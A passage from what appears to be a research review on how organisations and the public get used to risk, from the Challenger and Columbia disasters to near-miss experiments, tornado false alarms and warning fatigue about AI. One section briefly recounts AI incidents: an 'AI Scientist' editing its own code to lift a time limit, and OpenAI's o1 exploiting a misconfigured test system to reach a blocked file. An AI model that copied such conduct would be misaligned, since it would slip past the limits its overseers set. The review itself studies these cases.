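Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the danger signs looked less alarming at the time than they do now. Some were mixed. In 1984, for example, three flights in a row had O-ring damage, and then two had none. Others seemed unlikely to recur, like the cold of January 1985, which Thiokol described as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. When damage turned up on nearly every flight, it began to look normal for the boosters.

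Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flights to repair faults that were a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. It didn't do the same for problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, because a full investigation would have taken time and money, and NASA needed to keep to its schedule to secure funding from Congress. Senior officials knew about the erosion but depended on the booster team for the analysis, so the same conclusion tended to be approved at each of the four levels of the readiness review.

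This resembles the reasoning in Bostrom's scenario more than simple habituation. NASA's staff kept responding to the damage with measurements, calculations and written justifications, but they went from asking why the rings were eroding at all to asking whether they had eroded too much.

### Feynman on survival as evidence

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A NASA range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for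 mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100.

The 24 safe flights were weak evidence for choosing between these estimates. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 per cent. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have been only 56 per cent confident in the managers' figure after those flights. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at about 12 per cent per flight. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

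Feynman argued that the damage was more informative than the safe landings. The designers had not meant the O-rings to erode, so erosion showed that they didn't understand the joint and that the damage could be worse on the next flight. He compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

Feynman also objected to officials' use of the term "safety factor". They claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. He compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it hasn't collapsed, because its builders designed it not to crack at all. The formula for predicting erosion wasn't reassuring either, because engineers had fitted it to scattered data and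 some measurements were twice what it predicted.

Feynman then looked at the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight, to see whether the same thing had happened there. NASA had originally approved an engine for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, it set a limit of 1,375 seconds at full power, the shortest running time after which inspectors had found a crack. Finally, officials argued that a blade had to break, not just crack, to count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

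### How Columbia repeated the pattern

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the front edge of a wing. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to come loose, just as they had not expected gas to reach the O-rings. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, cite the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's finding that foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions. Months before the disaster, NASA had downgraded the problem from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item". A few days after the break-up, the programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that hit the wing and discounted it as the probable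 cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

The board, whose staff included Vaughan, compared the two accidents systematically and found few differences in their organisational causes. Simple ignorance can't easily explain the similarity, because everyone at NASA knew about *Challenger*. The agency had since reviewed its whole list of critical parts, started recording every anomaly, and brought engineers and astronauts into the final reviews.

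Vaughan gives several reasons why these reforms failed. The Commission wanted a central safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but the safety staff at each of its centres still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Later budget decisions by the White House and Congress undid other improvements. Vaughan also faults the Commission for blaming individual managers and their procedures more than the pressures on them. NASA transferred some of those managers and others retired early, but their successors faced much the same pressures.

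Keeping better records did not solve the problem either. Sedlar and colleagues describe work by Dillon and others, who plotted the number of anomalies NASA staff reported on each mission and found that it fell over time before both disasters. Dillon's team thinks staff had stopped reporting familiar anomalies rather than fixing them. Both would look the same on a chart, so a manager could have presented the decline as progress, much as the optimist does with falling incidents in Karnofsky's story.

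### Rule-breaking, calculation and drift

Vaughan meant something narrower by "normalization of deviance" than the bad work habits it is often used to describe. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she began by looking for misconduct. The Commission's report seemed to describe managers who had broken rules, hidden problems and risked lives to keep to a schedule. She closely studied the three most controversial apparent violations and, in the thirteenth month of the project, discovered that all three had complied with NASA's rules. The O-ring waivers, for example, followed a formal procedure, though they look reckless to an outsider.

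Vaughan therefore rejected the picture of "amorally calculating managers" who know the danger and accept it for gain. She concluded that the disaster came from mistake rather than misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as writing that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because analysis and successful missions had convinced people that flying was safe. Her account is largely compatible with Feynman's criticism of the inference behind that belief, since a flight can be dangerous even when people sincerely believe it is safe.

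Her account fits 1984 better than the last months of 1985. By then Boisjoly and Ebeling were writing about disaster as a real possibility, so not everyone still believed the joint was safe. Some evidence also suggests that schedule pressure affected earlier decisions. NASA signed the 1983 waiver less than a week before a launch, and two officials told the Commission's investigators that its purpose was to let that launch go ahead. Weeks denied it. This evidence doesn't prove that anyone knowingly traded lives for a schedule. But alarm rose sharply among the people who knew the joint best while launches continued, so a general loss of fear can't be the whole explanation.

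Other researchers write about *drift*, which can happen without a visible warning or a formal decision. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online guide to this work, summarises three versions. Jens Rasmussen pictured an organisation operating within three boundaries, beyond which it would go bankrupt, overwork its staff or have an accident. Pressure to save money and effort pushes it away from the first two boundaries and towards the third, which nobody can see clearly. Scott Snook studied a 1994 incident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. He called the underlying process practical drift, in which what people do slowly departs from written procedures. Sidney Dekker describes how workers' shortcuts and small local improvements can add up to failure.

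| | Does anyone break the written rules? | Do the people responsible see serious danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate rule-breaking | Yes, knowingly | Not always |
| Amoral calculation | Often | Yes, and they accept it for gain |
| Normalization of deviance, as Vaughan found it | Not necessarily | They see a warning, review it and decide that it is acceptable |
| Drift | Often, a little at a time | Usually not, because each step is small |

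Real cases don't always fit in one row. In 2012 the captain of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* left his course to pass close to an Italian island, and 32 people died when the ship hit it. He left the course deliberately, but such "salutes" had become a local tradition, and a criminal suit accused the company of promoting them as marketing.

### Evidence from other industries

Sedlar and colleagues studied whether the idea of normalization of deviance holds outside NASA. They searched four databases, found 147 papers and kept 33 about safety in industries such as health care, oil, aviation and rail, excluding papers that dealt only with the shuttle disasters. They identified seven recurring components in the 33 papers: growing used to risk, pressure to produce, badly designed procedures or workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of bad consequences, and how well the organization responds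 to early warnings.

For example, some clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient has fully woken from the anaesthetic, because the next operation is waiting. Experienced pilots report getting used to bad weather, and take more risks in it than less experienced pilots. New safety equipment can also backfire if staff treat it as a solution and drop older precautions.

Pressure to produce appears in 11 of the 14 health-care papers, but only three of those discuss people growing used to risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on oil, chemicals, nuclear power and similar industries. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that the difference may partly reflect a medical culture of individual blame, in which people are less open about growing used to risk. In health care and firefighting, a shortcut may also save a life, so departing from procedure isn't always the more dangerous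 choice.

The review is fairly weak evidence. Most of the papers discuss the concept or reanalyse existing reports, and few collected new data. One person did the coding, and nobody has tested the resulting model. The researchers also searched for papers using the names of the concept, so they were likely to find papers that presented it as useful. The review shows that specialists in many industries recognise the pattern, but it can't show how much the pattern raises the risk of an accident.

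### Hindsight and the missing cases

The most serious problem with the theory of normalization of deviance is that investigators start with organisations that have had disasters, then search their files for anomalies that someone accepted. Suppose an agency tolerates 1,000 anomalies and two of them destroy a spacecraft. Every disaster will then have a tolerated anomaly behind it, although 998 of the 1,000 did no harm. To learn how often accepted anomalies lead to disaster, researchers would have to list all the anomalies an organisation had accepted as of some date and follow them forward. Vaughan says the shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission, so NASA's list would have been long.

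Dekker similarly argues, as *Rasmussen and practical drift* reports, that there may be just as many departures from procedure before safe outcomes as before accidents. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, thinks that drift is usually a "drift to success", as people gradually learn to handle situations that the rules didn't cover. If so, an organisation that treated every departure as a step towards disaster would lose a good deal of useful learning.

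Feynman's study of the main engines partly answers this, because he chose a part that had not failed. He found the same loosening of standards there, which suggests that it was a general habit at NASA and not something investigators saw only in the part whose failure had killed people. But the engines' record also supports Dekker, because they never caused the loss of a shuttle, and by the time Feynman wrote, engineers had changed the blades, which seemed to stop the cracks.

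The *Columbia* accident is better evidence for Vaughan's theory, because she had published it seven years earlier and it described the accident well with little alteration. But *Columbia* is only one more disaster, at the same agency. Vaughan hadn't predicted which anomaly would be fatal, and nobody has counted the organisations that fit her description and never had an accident.

Hindsight also makes it difficult to judge how predictable the Challenger accident was. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident. The accident looks predictable in a chart drawn afterwards with temperature on the axis, but before the launch, temperature was one of several possible factors, along with the putty and the leak checks.

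Vaughan's defence is that she worked from documents written before the accident, including engineering risk assessments for every shuttle launch, and tried to work out what the evidence had meant to the people who wrote them. Defenders of the theory can also point out that Ray wrote his memos in the 1970s and Boisjoly wrote his in 1985. This reply is good but incomplete, because the Commission could demand every document about the boosters, which filled the archive with worried memos about them. Engineers may have written equally worried memos about parts that never failed, but nobody would have had much reason to collect them.

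The theory needs a way to tell ordinary learning from normalization before anything has gone wrong, and Feynman's appendix suggests one. An organisation is learning if it understands why the anomaly happens and its predictions hold up, and normalizing if a prediction fails and it keeps going on a new justification. By this test, NASA could probably have kept flying the shuttle in March 1984, since the erosion was well within the calculated limit, but not in June 1985, seven months before *Challenger*'s last launch. By then, a ring that could supposedly lose no more than 0.090 inches had lost 0.171.

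## How people judge familiar risks and near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but, by luck or by design, did not. Every shuttle flight that returned with an eroded O-ring was a near miss. Experiments can show how such events change people's minds while avoiding the hindsight that affects accident files, because researchers decide in advance who hears about a near miss and then compare their choices with those of people who don't.

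### Near misses that reassure

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested students and NASA employees and contractors. Participants first rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They gave the near-miss manager about the same ratings as the successful one, and gave quite different ratings to the manager whose mission failed. Both the students and the NASA participants did this.

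In a later experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover and could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. Everyone received the same data on failures, but the group that also read a paragraph about near misses took more risk.

The people who took more risk felt safer, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association, while the estimate comes from following rules. If they are right, showing people the correct probability won't do much to restore their caution, because they may already accept it.

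Treating a near miss as a plain success also discards evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks a valve has a 10 per cent chance of sticking on each flight and a stuck valve has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the craft, so she puts the risk of loss at 5 per cent per flight. She holds the first belief about as firmly as if she had seen one valve stick in ten flights, and the second as if she had seen one of two stuck valves destroy a craft. On the next flight, the valve sticks and the craft survives. She should now count two stuck valves in 11 flights and one loss in three stuck valves, which raises her estimate to about 6.1 per cent. If the valve had worked normally, her estimate would have fallen to about 4.5 per cent.

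If she had already known exactly how often valves stick, the craft's survival would have been good news, and she should have lowered her estimate to 3.3 per cent. Some relief after a near miss can therefore be reasonable, but it is much less reasonable when the near miss is also the first sign that a part can fail at all.

Dillon and Tinsley later studied responses to floods and hurricanes with Cronin in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). People who had a near miss in mind chose less insurance and were less willing to evacuate. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

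The results for experts suggest that technical knowledge alone isn't enough to make people treat near misses as warnings. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace-safety staff, says that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing near misses as warnings before an accident happens. That may be true of people whose job is to collect and study near misses. AI developers resemble the NASA staff, since they know their systems well and also have reasons to want the next launch to go ahead.

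### Near misses that alarm

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can make people less careful or more careful, depending on how they interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of the next hazard and took fewer precautions. This effect was weaker when people saw the near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and they were more inclined to protect themselves. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

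In *Close encounters*, an overview of this research, Dillon calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". People can usually interpret a near miss either way. If a clump of trees stops a mudslide just above a house, the owner may conclude that the house is in a safe place, or that only the trees saved it. Dillon thinks the interpretation changes how dangerous the hazard seems, but not how likely people think it is.

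AI incidents are just as open to interpretation. An engineer could fairly describe the failed attempt on the AI Security Institute's testing systems as a success for the institute's security or as an attempted break-in that might have succeeded against weaker defences. Developers have an interest in the first description, and they often write the first public account of what their models did.

Dillon and Tinsley define a near miss as a disaster averted by chance, which complicates the comparison with an attack stopped by a safeguard. Stopping an attack is some evidence that the safeguard works, but it might not stop a more capable attacker.

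Not every experiment finds that near misses reassure people. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) paid 160 participants to play up to 18 rounds with a roulette wheel of 18 fields. One field cost an uninsured player 18 units of the experiment's currency and the others cost nothing, so a fair price for insurance was one unit. A near-loss was a spin that stopped right next to the losing field. Some participants privately stated what insurance was worth to them, under rules that gave them no reason to bluff, and near-losses didn't significantly change their answers. Others traded insurance with one another, and buyers bid about 0.26 units more after a near-loss. The average bid across the whole experiment was 2.2 units.

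Heinrich and colleagues think the traders were partly reacting to how they expected other people to react. They criticise the earlier near-miss studies for relying on hypothetical stories, although Dillon and Tinsley did describe payoffs to the students in the rover experiment. In the roulette experiment, however, everyone could see the wheel and knew the odds, so a near-loss taught them nothing. An AI incident usually reveals something new about the system. The argument from habituation is mostly about what people do with that information, which the roulette experiment doesn't test.

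Actual losses have changed whole industries. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) recounts that insurers ignored catastrophe modeller Karen Clark's warnings about the risk of a major hurricane in Florida until Hurricane Andrew struck. The industry then transformed its use of risk models. Insurers now use updated storm tracks to recalculate hurricane risk after each near miss, whether or not their staff feel frightened. Undark's review of Serhii Plokhy's book on nuclear accidents reports that he found every country that suffered one learned from it and added precautions.

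These precedents support the view that AI accidents will teach caution. They also show that it can take a disaster to do so, and a society can learn this way only if it survives the disaster. Clark's warning was available before the hurricane and cost very little, but insurers became cautious only after the hurricane.

Managers can act before a loss occurs. Design World describes a study, co-written by a researcher named Madsen, of in-flight anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. People were more likely to recognise near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the project's importance. The evidence comes from real organisations over two decades, so it is more directly relevant to AI companies than a vignette. However, leaders were not assigned to missions at random, and those who stress safety may also differ in other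 ways.

### Learning the odds from experience

Most uses of a reliable AI system don't produce even a near miss, so a user who learns only from her own experience has to judge the chance of a serious failure from a long run of ordinary results. Psychologists study a simple version of this problem, which they call *decisions from experience*.

In a typical experiment, participants see two boxes on a screen, each with a hidden set of payoffs. They draw from either box as often as they like, then make one choice that counts. Another group reads the payoffs and their probabilities and chooses without drawing. In a related design, which Barron and Erev used in 2003, every draw affects what participants are paid. This is closer to how people learn about AI, because participants are exposed to the risk while they learn about it.

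Hertwig and colleagues compared the two ways of learning in 2004, and Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, reproduce the results:

| The gamble and the sure alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
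| 80% chance of losing 4, or a sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or a sure gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or a sure gain of 3 | 36% | 88% |

The first row matters most for AI. The gamble usually loses nothing and occasionally loses a lot, and its average loss of 3.2 is slightly worse than the sure loss. Twice as many people accepted it after sampling as after reading about it. In all four rows, people who sampled acted as if the rare outcome mattered less, whether it was good or bad.

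Arithmetic explains much of this. If each draw carries a 5 per cent chance of a loss, about 60 out of 100 people who each draw ten times will never see one (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and they may well conclude that there is no risk. The other 40 each see at least one loss, and on average they see losses in about 12.5 per cent of their draws, two and a half times the true rate. Experience therefore leaves most people too calm and the rest too worried, even though the average rate across all 100 is correct.

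The rarer a failure is, the larger the majority of people who have not seen it. If an AI agent did something seriously harmful once in 10,000 uses, about 90 per cent of people would get through 1,000 uses without seeing it. A developer serving a million uses a day would see about 100 cases a day. A user and the developer could then hold very different opinions of the same model, each based on what they had seen.

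People are much less likely to miss a rare loss if they share their experience. Ten people who each draw ten times from the 5 per cent box make 100 draws between them, and the chance that none of them sees a loss is only 0.6 per cent. News reports and public incident databases pool experience of AI in the same way, provided that people recognise failures and report them, but pooling doesn't help with a catastrophe that has never happened.

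The meta-analysis covers more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. When people could decide when to stop drawing, they typically drew about 20 times in total, and in 36 per cent of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. Wulff and colleagues identify small samples as the largest cause of the gap between description and experience. But when they looked only at cases in which a person's draws matched the true odds to within a tenth, the gap still appeared in five of the six problems with enough data. People seem to give rare outcomes less weight when they learn about them from experience, even if they have seen them about as often as the true odds predict.

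The gap was about 20 percentage points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing. When both options were risky, it nearly vanished on one measure and shrank on the other. Many decisions about AI are also between two risky options, such as a patient's choice between a doctor and a diagnostic model, or a city's choice between human and automated drivers. The larger gap is more relevant when people can decline to use an AI system or a company can delay releasing it.

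People who read the odds tend to give rare events more weight than their probability warrants, so the gap between their judgments and those of people who learn from experience doesn't prove that experience is the worse guide. A reader who sees a 1 per cent estimate of catastrophe may overreact to it for much the same reason that a user who has never seen a failure underreacts.

Drawing another sample in these experiments is a way of checking, so the number of draws is one measure of vigilance. Wulff and colleagues cite two studies by Frey and others in which fearful participants drew 45 times, while happy ones drew 28 times in one study and six in the other. This is the most direct support here for the premise that less alarm means less checking, but it compares fear with happiness, and the calm of someone used to a machine may have a different effect. People also drew about two fewer samples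 per problem in the second half of a session. Wulff and colleagues attribute this mostly to greater efficiency, because the gap didn't grow. Similarly, someone who checks an AI system less often may have become careless or may have learned where to look.

It is less clear whether people give an old failure less weight after a long run without another. Of 21 studies that tested whether people give more weight to recent outcomes than to earlier ones, ten found that they do, nine found no effect and two found the opposite.

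These experiments still involve only small gambles in a laboratory. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) notes that most of the research uses two options and numerical feedback. Participants can easily see when a draw loses, but an AI's bad legal advice may go unnoticed for years. The boxes also keep the same odds throughout, while an AI service's odds of failure change when its developer replaces the model. The experiments therefore support the premise that a good record lowers people's guard against rare failures of a system they know, but they provide little evidence about whether people would carry that attitude over to its successor.

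### Dread and familiarity

Losing a few euros in a laboratory doesn't produce the terror that some people feel about AI. Research on how people feel about hazards began largely with Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*. They asked members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether it is new, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

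Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so in later work Slovic and his colleagues reduced them to two main dimensions. One is *dread*, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other is how *unknown* a hazard seems, which is high when it is new, hard to observe, slow to do harm or poorly understood by science. This approach, called the psychometric paradigm, helps explain why people can fear nuclear power more than cars, which kill far more of them. Participants rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of nearly every scale.

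Familiarity should make a technology seem less unknown, but it needn't make its worst outcome less dreadful. Dread predicts how risky ordinary people think a technology is, and how strictly they want governments to regulate it, better than unfamiliarity does. The psychometric account therefore predicts that people who get used to AI will become somewhat calmer but still want strict regulation, as long as they still picture a catastrophe when they think about AI. This counts against a simple version of the habituation argument, in which daily use removes all concern.

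There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this prediction. First, respondents rated dread on a scale that ran from risks people have learned to live with and can think about calmly to risks they dread at gut level. Getting used to a hazard therefore lowers its dread score almost by definition, so the two dimensions aren't as separate as the theory requires. Second, the researchers compared different hazards at one time instead of following a single technology over the years as it became part of daily life. Nuclear power is also an awkward precedent for chatbots, because most people never operate a reactor. People use chatbots daily, by choice, and can close the window, which should make a chatbot feel more like a car.

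Recent research places AI on the worrying side of both dimensions. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which compares attitudes to AI with attitudes to road safety, describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. This description comes from studies published in 2024 and 2025, and the paper doesn't map AI on the two dimensions itself. AI's novelty should fade first with years of use. Perceived control could rise or fall, since people become more skilled with AI tools while the tools increasingly act on their own.

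The answer may also depend on what people have in mind when a researcher asks about "AI". *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) asked participants how concerned they were about 12 named risks. It then described ten realistic applications without naming the dangers, and asked how risky each seemed and how willing participants would be to adopt it. It used both methods because people judge concrete situations differently from abstract descriptions. Someone could become comfortable with every application on such a list and still dread AI in general. If "AI" comes to mean the assistant that books her train tickets, her dread could fade even though the worst a future system could do hasn't changed.

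Familiarity also affects how people respond to accidents. In a 1987 article, Slovic argued that an accident's social impact depends partly on what people think it signals about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A much smaller accident at a nuclear plant can cause great alarm, because people take it as a sign that the experts don't have the technology under control. If AI becomes as familiar as trains, people may dismiss an incident that would once have shocked them as an ordinary malfunction, even if the model involved is far more capable than earlier ones.

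## Why repeated warnings lose force

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Few experts agreed, and many people ridiculed him. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superhuman AI, named a pattern after him in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others rightly dismiss it because current technology doesn't justify it. When the technology improves, they say, people who raise the same alarm struggle to be heard because society has learned not to take it seriously.

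In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander similarly concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He recalls that in 2010 people could easily say what a dangerous AI would do: lie to its users, do things its makers never wanted, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done versions of all these things, and hardly anyone was frightened.

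His main examples date from 2024. The Japanese company Sakana built an "AI Scientist" that wrote research papers under a time limit. When it ran out of time, it edited its own code to remove the limit. Jimmy Koppel, a programmer who looked into the case, found a mundane explanation. The system's coding tool had shown the model a timeout error and asked it for a fix. In the other case, OpenAI asked its model o1, nicknamed Strawberry, to break into a protected file but accidentally made the file unreachable. The model found a badly configured part of the testing system and used it to start a new copy of the target that contained the file. OpenAI called this benign but also said it showed key elements of power seeking.

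Both explanations are correct but incomplete. The people who worried about AI in 2010 thought a machine could be dangerous without malice. They feared that it would pursue its assigned goal by means nobody had thought to forbid, which is a fair description of what o1 did. Knowing how a behaviour came about makes it less mysterious, but the danger depends on what the system could have done with more ability and wider access.

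Sometimes the old test was a bad one. When Alexander studied philosophy around 2004, many philosophers thought that a computer that called itself conscious, without anyone having programmed it to, probably was. Language models trained on human writing constantly call themselves conscious unless their makers stop them, so the claim is now poor evidence, and people had good reason to drop the test. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think LaMDA was conscious either, but they object that the companies responded by training their models not to make such claims, which did nothing to settle whether the models are conscious. They describe society crossing a "dull reddish-brown line" before it reaches the bright red one, and getting used to ignoring the line as its colour slowly changes.

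Repeated warnings could lose force through three processes. In a *false-alarm effect*, people stop responding to warnings because earlier ones proved wrong. Habituation to a warning needs only repetition, so it can happen even if every warning was correct. A shifting baseline can occur without any warnings, because people compare each new system with the last one. The Lemoine effect is mainly a false-alarm effect, while the future Alexander imagines, in which "everyone knows" that AIs sometimes try to escape, is mainly a shifting baseline. A warner with a better record could overcome the false-alarm effect, and a warning in a new form could overcome habituation, but neither would help people whose baseline has shifted.

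### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so they are a good case for studying whether repeated warnings lose force. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. After controlling for other factors, areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher had 12 to 29 per cent more tornado deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

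In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a warning in their area to find out how they had responded, which casualty records don't show. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or any other protective action. But after the researchers controlled for other factors, a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were. About 65 per cent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of all warnings were false in most areas.

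This is puzzling because people can hardly lose patience with false alarms they haven't noticed. They may pick up a casual attitude to warnings from neighbours without knowing how many were false, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some way the researchers didn't measure. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. Respondents guessed that 39 per cent of local warnings were false, but the true average for their counties was about 87 per cent. The true figure didn't predict whether they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who take warnings seriously also remember more of the false ones. After a false alarm, respondents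 mostly reported relief and gratitude, and 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen next time.

These answers are self-reports, and people may overstate how sensibly they behave. The false-alarm rates also varied little, since about 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the period had been false, and this makes any effect hard for a survey to detect. Simmons and Sutter had much more variation in their data and counted deaths, so their result deserves more weight, though their method can't show what the victims were thinking. False alarms probably weaken people's response to tornado warnings, but they come nowhere near eliminating it.

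In Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that another alarm would still have given her a rush of panic, but that she would have waited to find out whether it was real before evacuating.

Even a good warning system for a rare danger will usually produce mostly false warnings, so waiting can be a mistake despite such a record. Suppose that ten of 1,000 AI models are dangerous, and that a group of experts warns about all ten and about one in five of the safe ones. Of its 208 warnings, 198, or 95 per cent, will be false. But a model the group warns about has a 4.8 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 per cent for models in general.

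If the experts warned about every model, their warnings would carry no information. Listeners should then return to their original estimate of 1 per cent, but would have no reason to go below it. In the fable, the boy's lies show that he is unreliable, but they don't make wolves less likely to come. Listeners should also raise their original estimate if new models can do more harm than the ones that prompted the earlier false alarms.

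AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in two ways that probably make the problem worse. A tornado warning expires within the hour, so people can see whether it was right. A warning that AI may one day escape human control has no such deadline, and listeners may decide it was wrong just because it hasn't happened yet. Also, a family can easily go down to the basement, while delaying a model can cost a company a great deal of money, so the company has more reason to find fault with whoever gives the warning.

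People also care why an alarm was false. Among Trainor and colleagues' respondents, the largest group described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. But 35 per cent described it as a warning without just cause, and a few spoke of being lied to. An honest early warning about AI may therefore weaken later warnings less than one that looks like advertising.

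### Seeing the same warning again

Habituation in the strict sense is easiest to observe on a computer screen. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further viewings.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether people also stop obeying warnings. In Vance, Jenkins and colleagues' *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), 102 students spent three weeks installing and reviewing phone apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. The students were told to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. They saw about five permission warnings each weekday. Just over half of the students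 always saw warnings with the same design. This group rejected 87 per cent of the risky apps at the start and 55 per cent by the end.

The other students saw warnings that kept changing in colour, layout or animation. They also rejected 87 per cent at the start, and were still rejecting 76 per cent at the end. The changing appearance gave them no new facts about the apps, so it must have worked by holding their attention. The remaining drop of 11 points could be further habituation, or the students may have noticed that installing a risky app did them no harm.

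In a survey at the end of the experiment, students from both groups rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average. They had been told beforehand that these permissions were dangerous, which may have raised their ratings. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that vigilance can fall a long way among people who still say they are worried.

This habituation is more like that of someone clicking through an AI agent's permission requests than that of a public tiring of warnings about AI. The students saw similar boxes several times a day, and their response partly recovered after a day without them. Public warnings about AI come from different people, in different words, often months apart. If the public ignores them, false alarms or shifting baselines are more likely explanations than habituation to the signal.

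### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

Researchers can measure a shifting baseline with weather, because temperature records stay fixed while people's expectations change. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion Twitter posts written across the United States between 2014 and 2016. They counted how often people mentioned the weather in weeks that were unusually hot or cold for their county relative to the 1980s.

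Moore and colleagues found that people posted more about unusual temperatures at first. But in counties where the same unusual cold had recurred for more than about five years, people no longer posted more about it, and they seemed to stop remarking on unusual heat even sooner. The pattern suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier. When the researchers applied this to a projection of severe warming, they found that the weather would seem only slightly warmer than normal throughout the century, and cooler than expected in about a quarter of years.

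People stopped commenting on extreme temperatures even though the temperatures still affected them. To check whether people had adapted, the researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts gloomier after years of exposure.

Posts about the weather don't measure concern about the climate, and people may stop mentioning the heat because everyone else already knows about it. The time scale may not carry over to AI either. If people in December 2026 compared AI with what it could do two to eight years earlier, with the systems of 2018 to 2024, they would find it astonishing. A shifting baseline could hide AI's progress only if expectations adjusted within months. That is possible, since new models arrive much more often than once a year, but the weather data can't establish it.

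### When rarer threats make people see more of them

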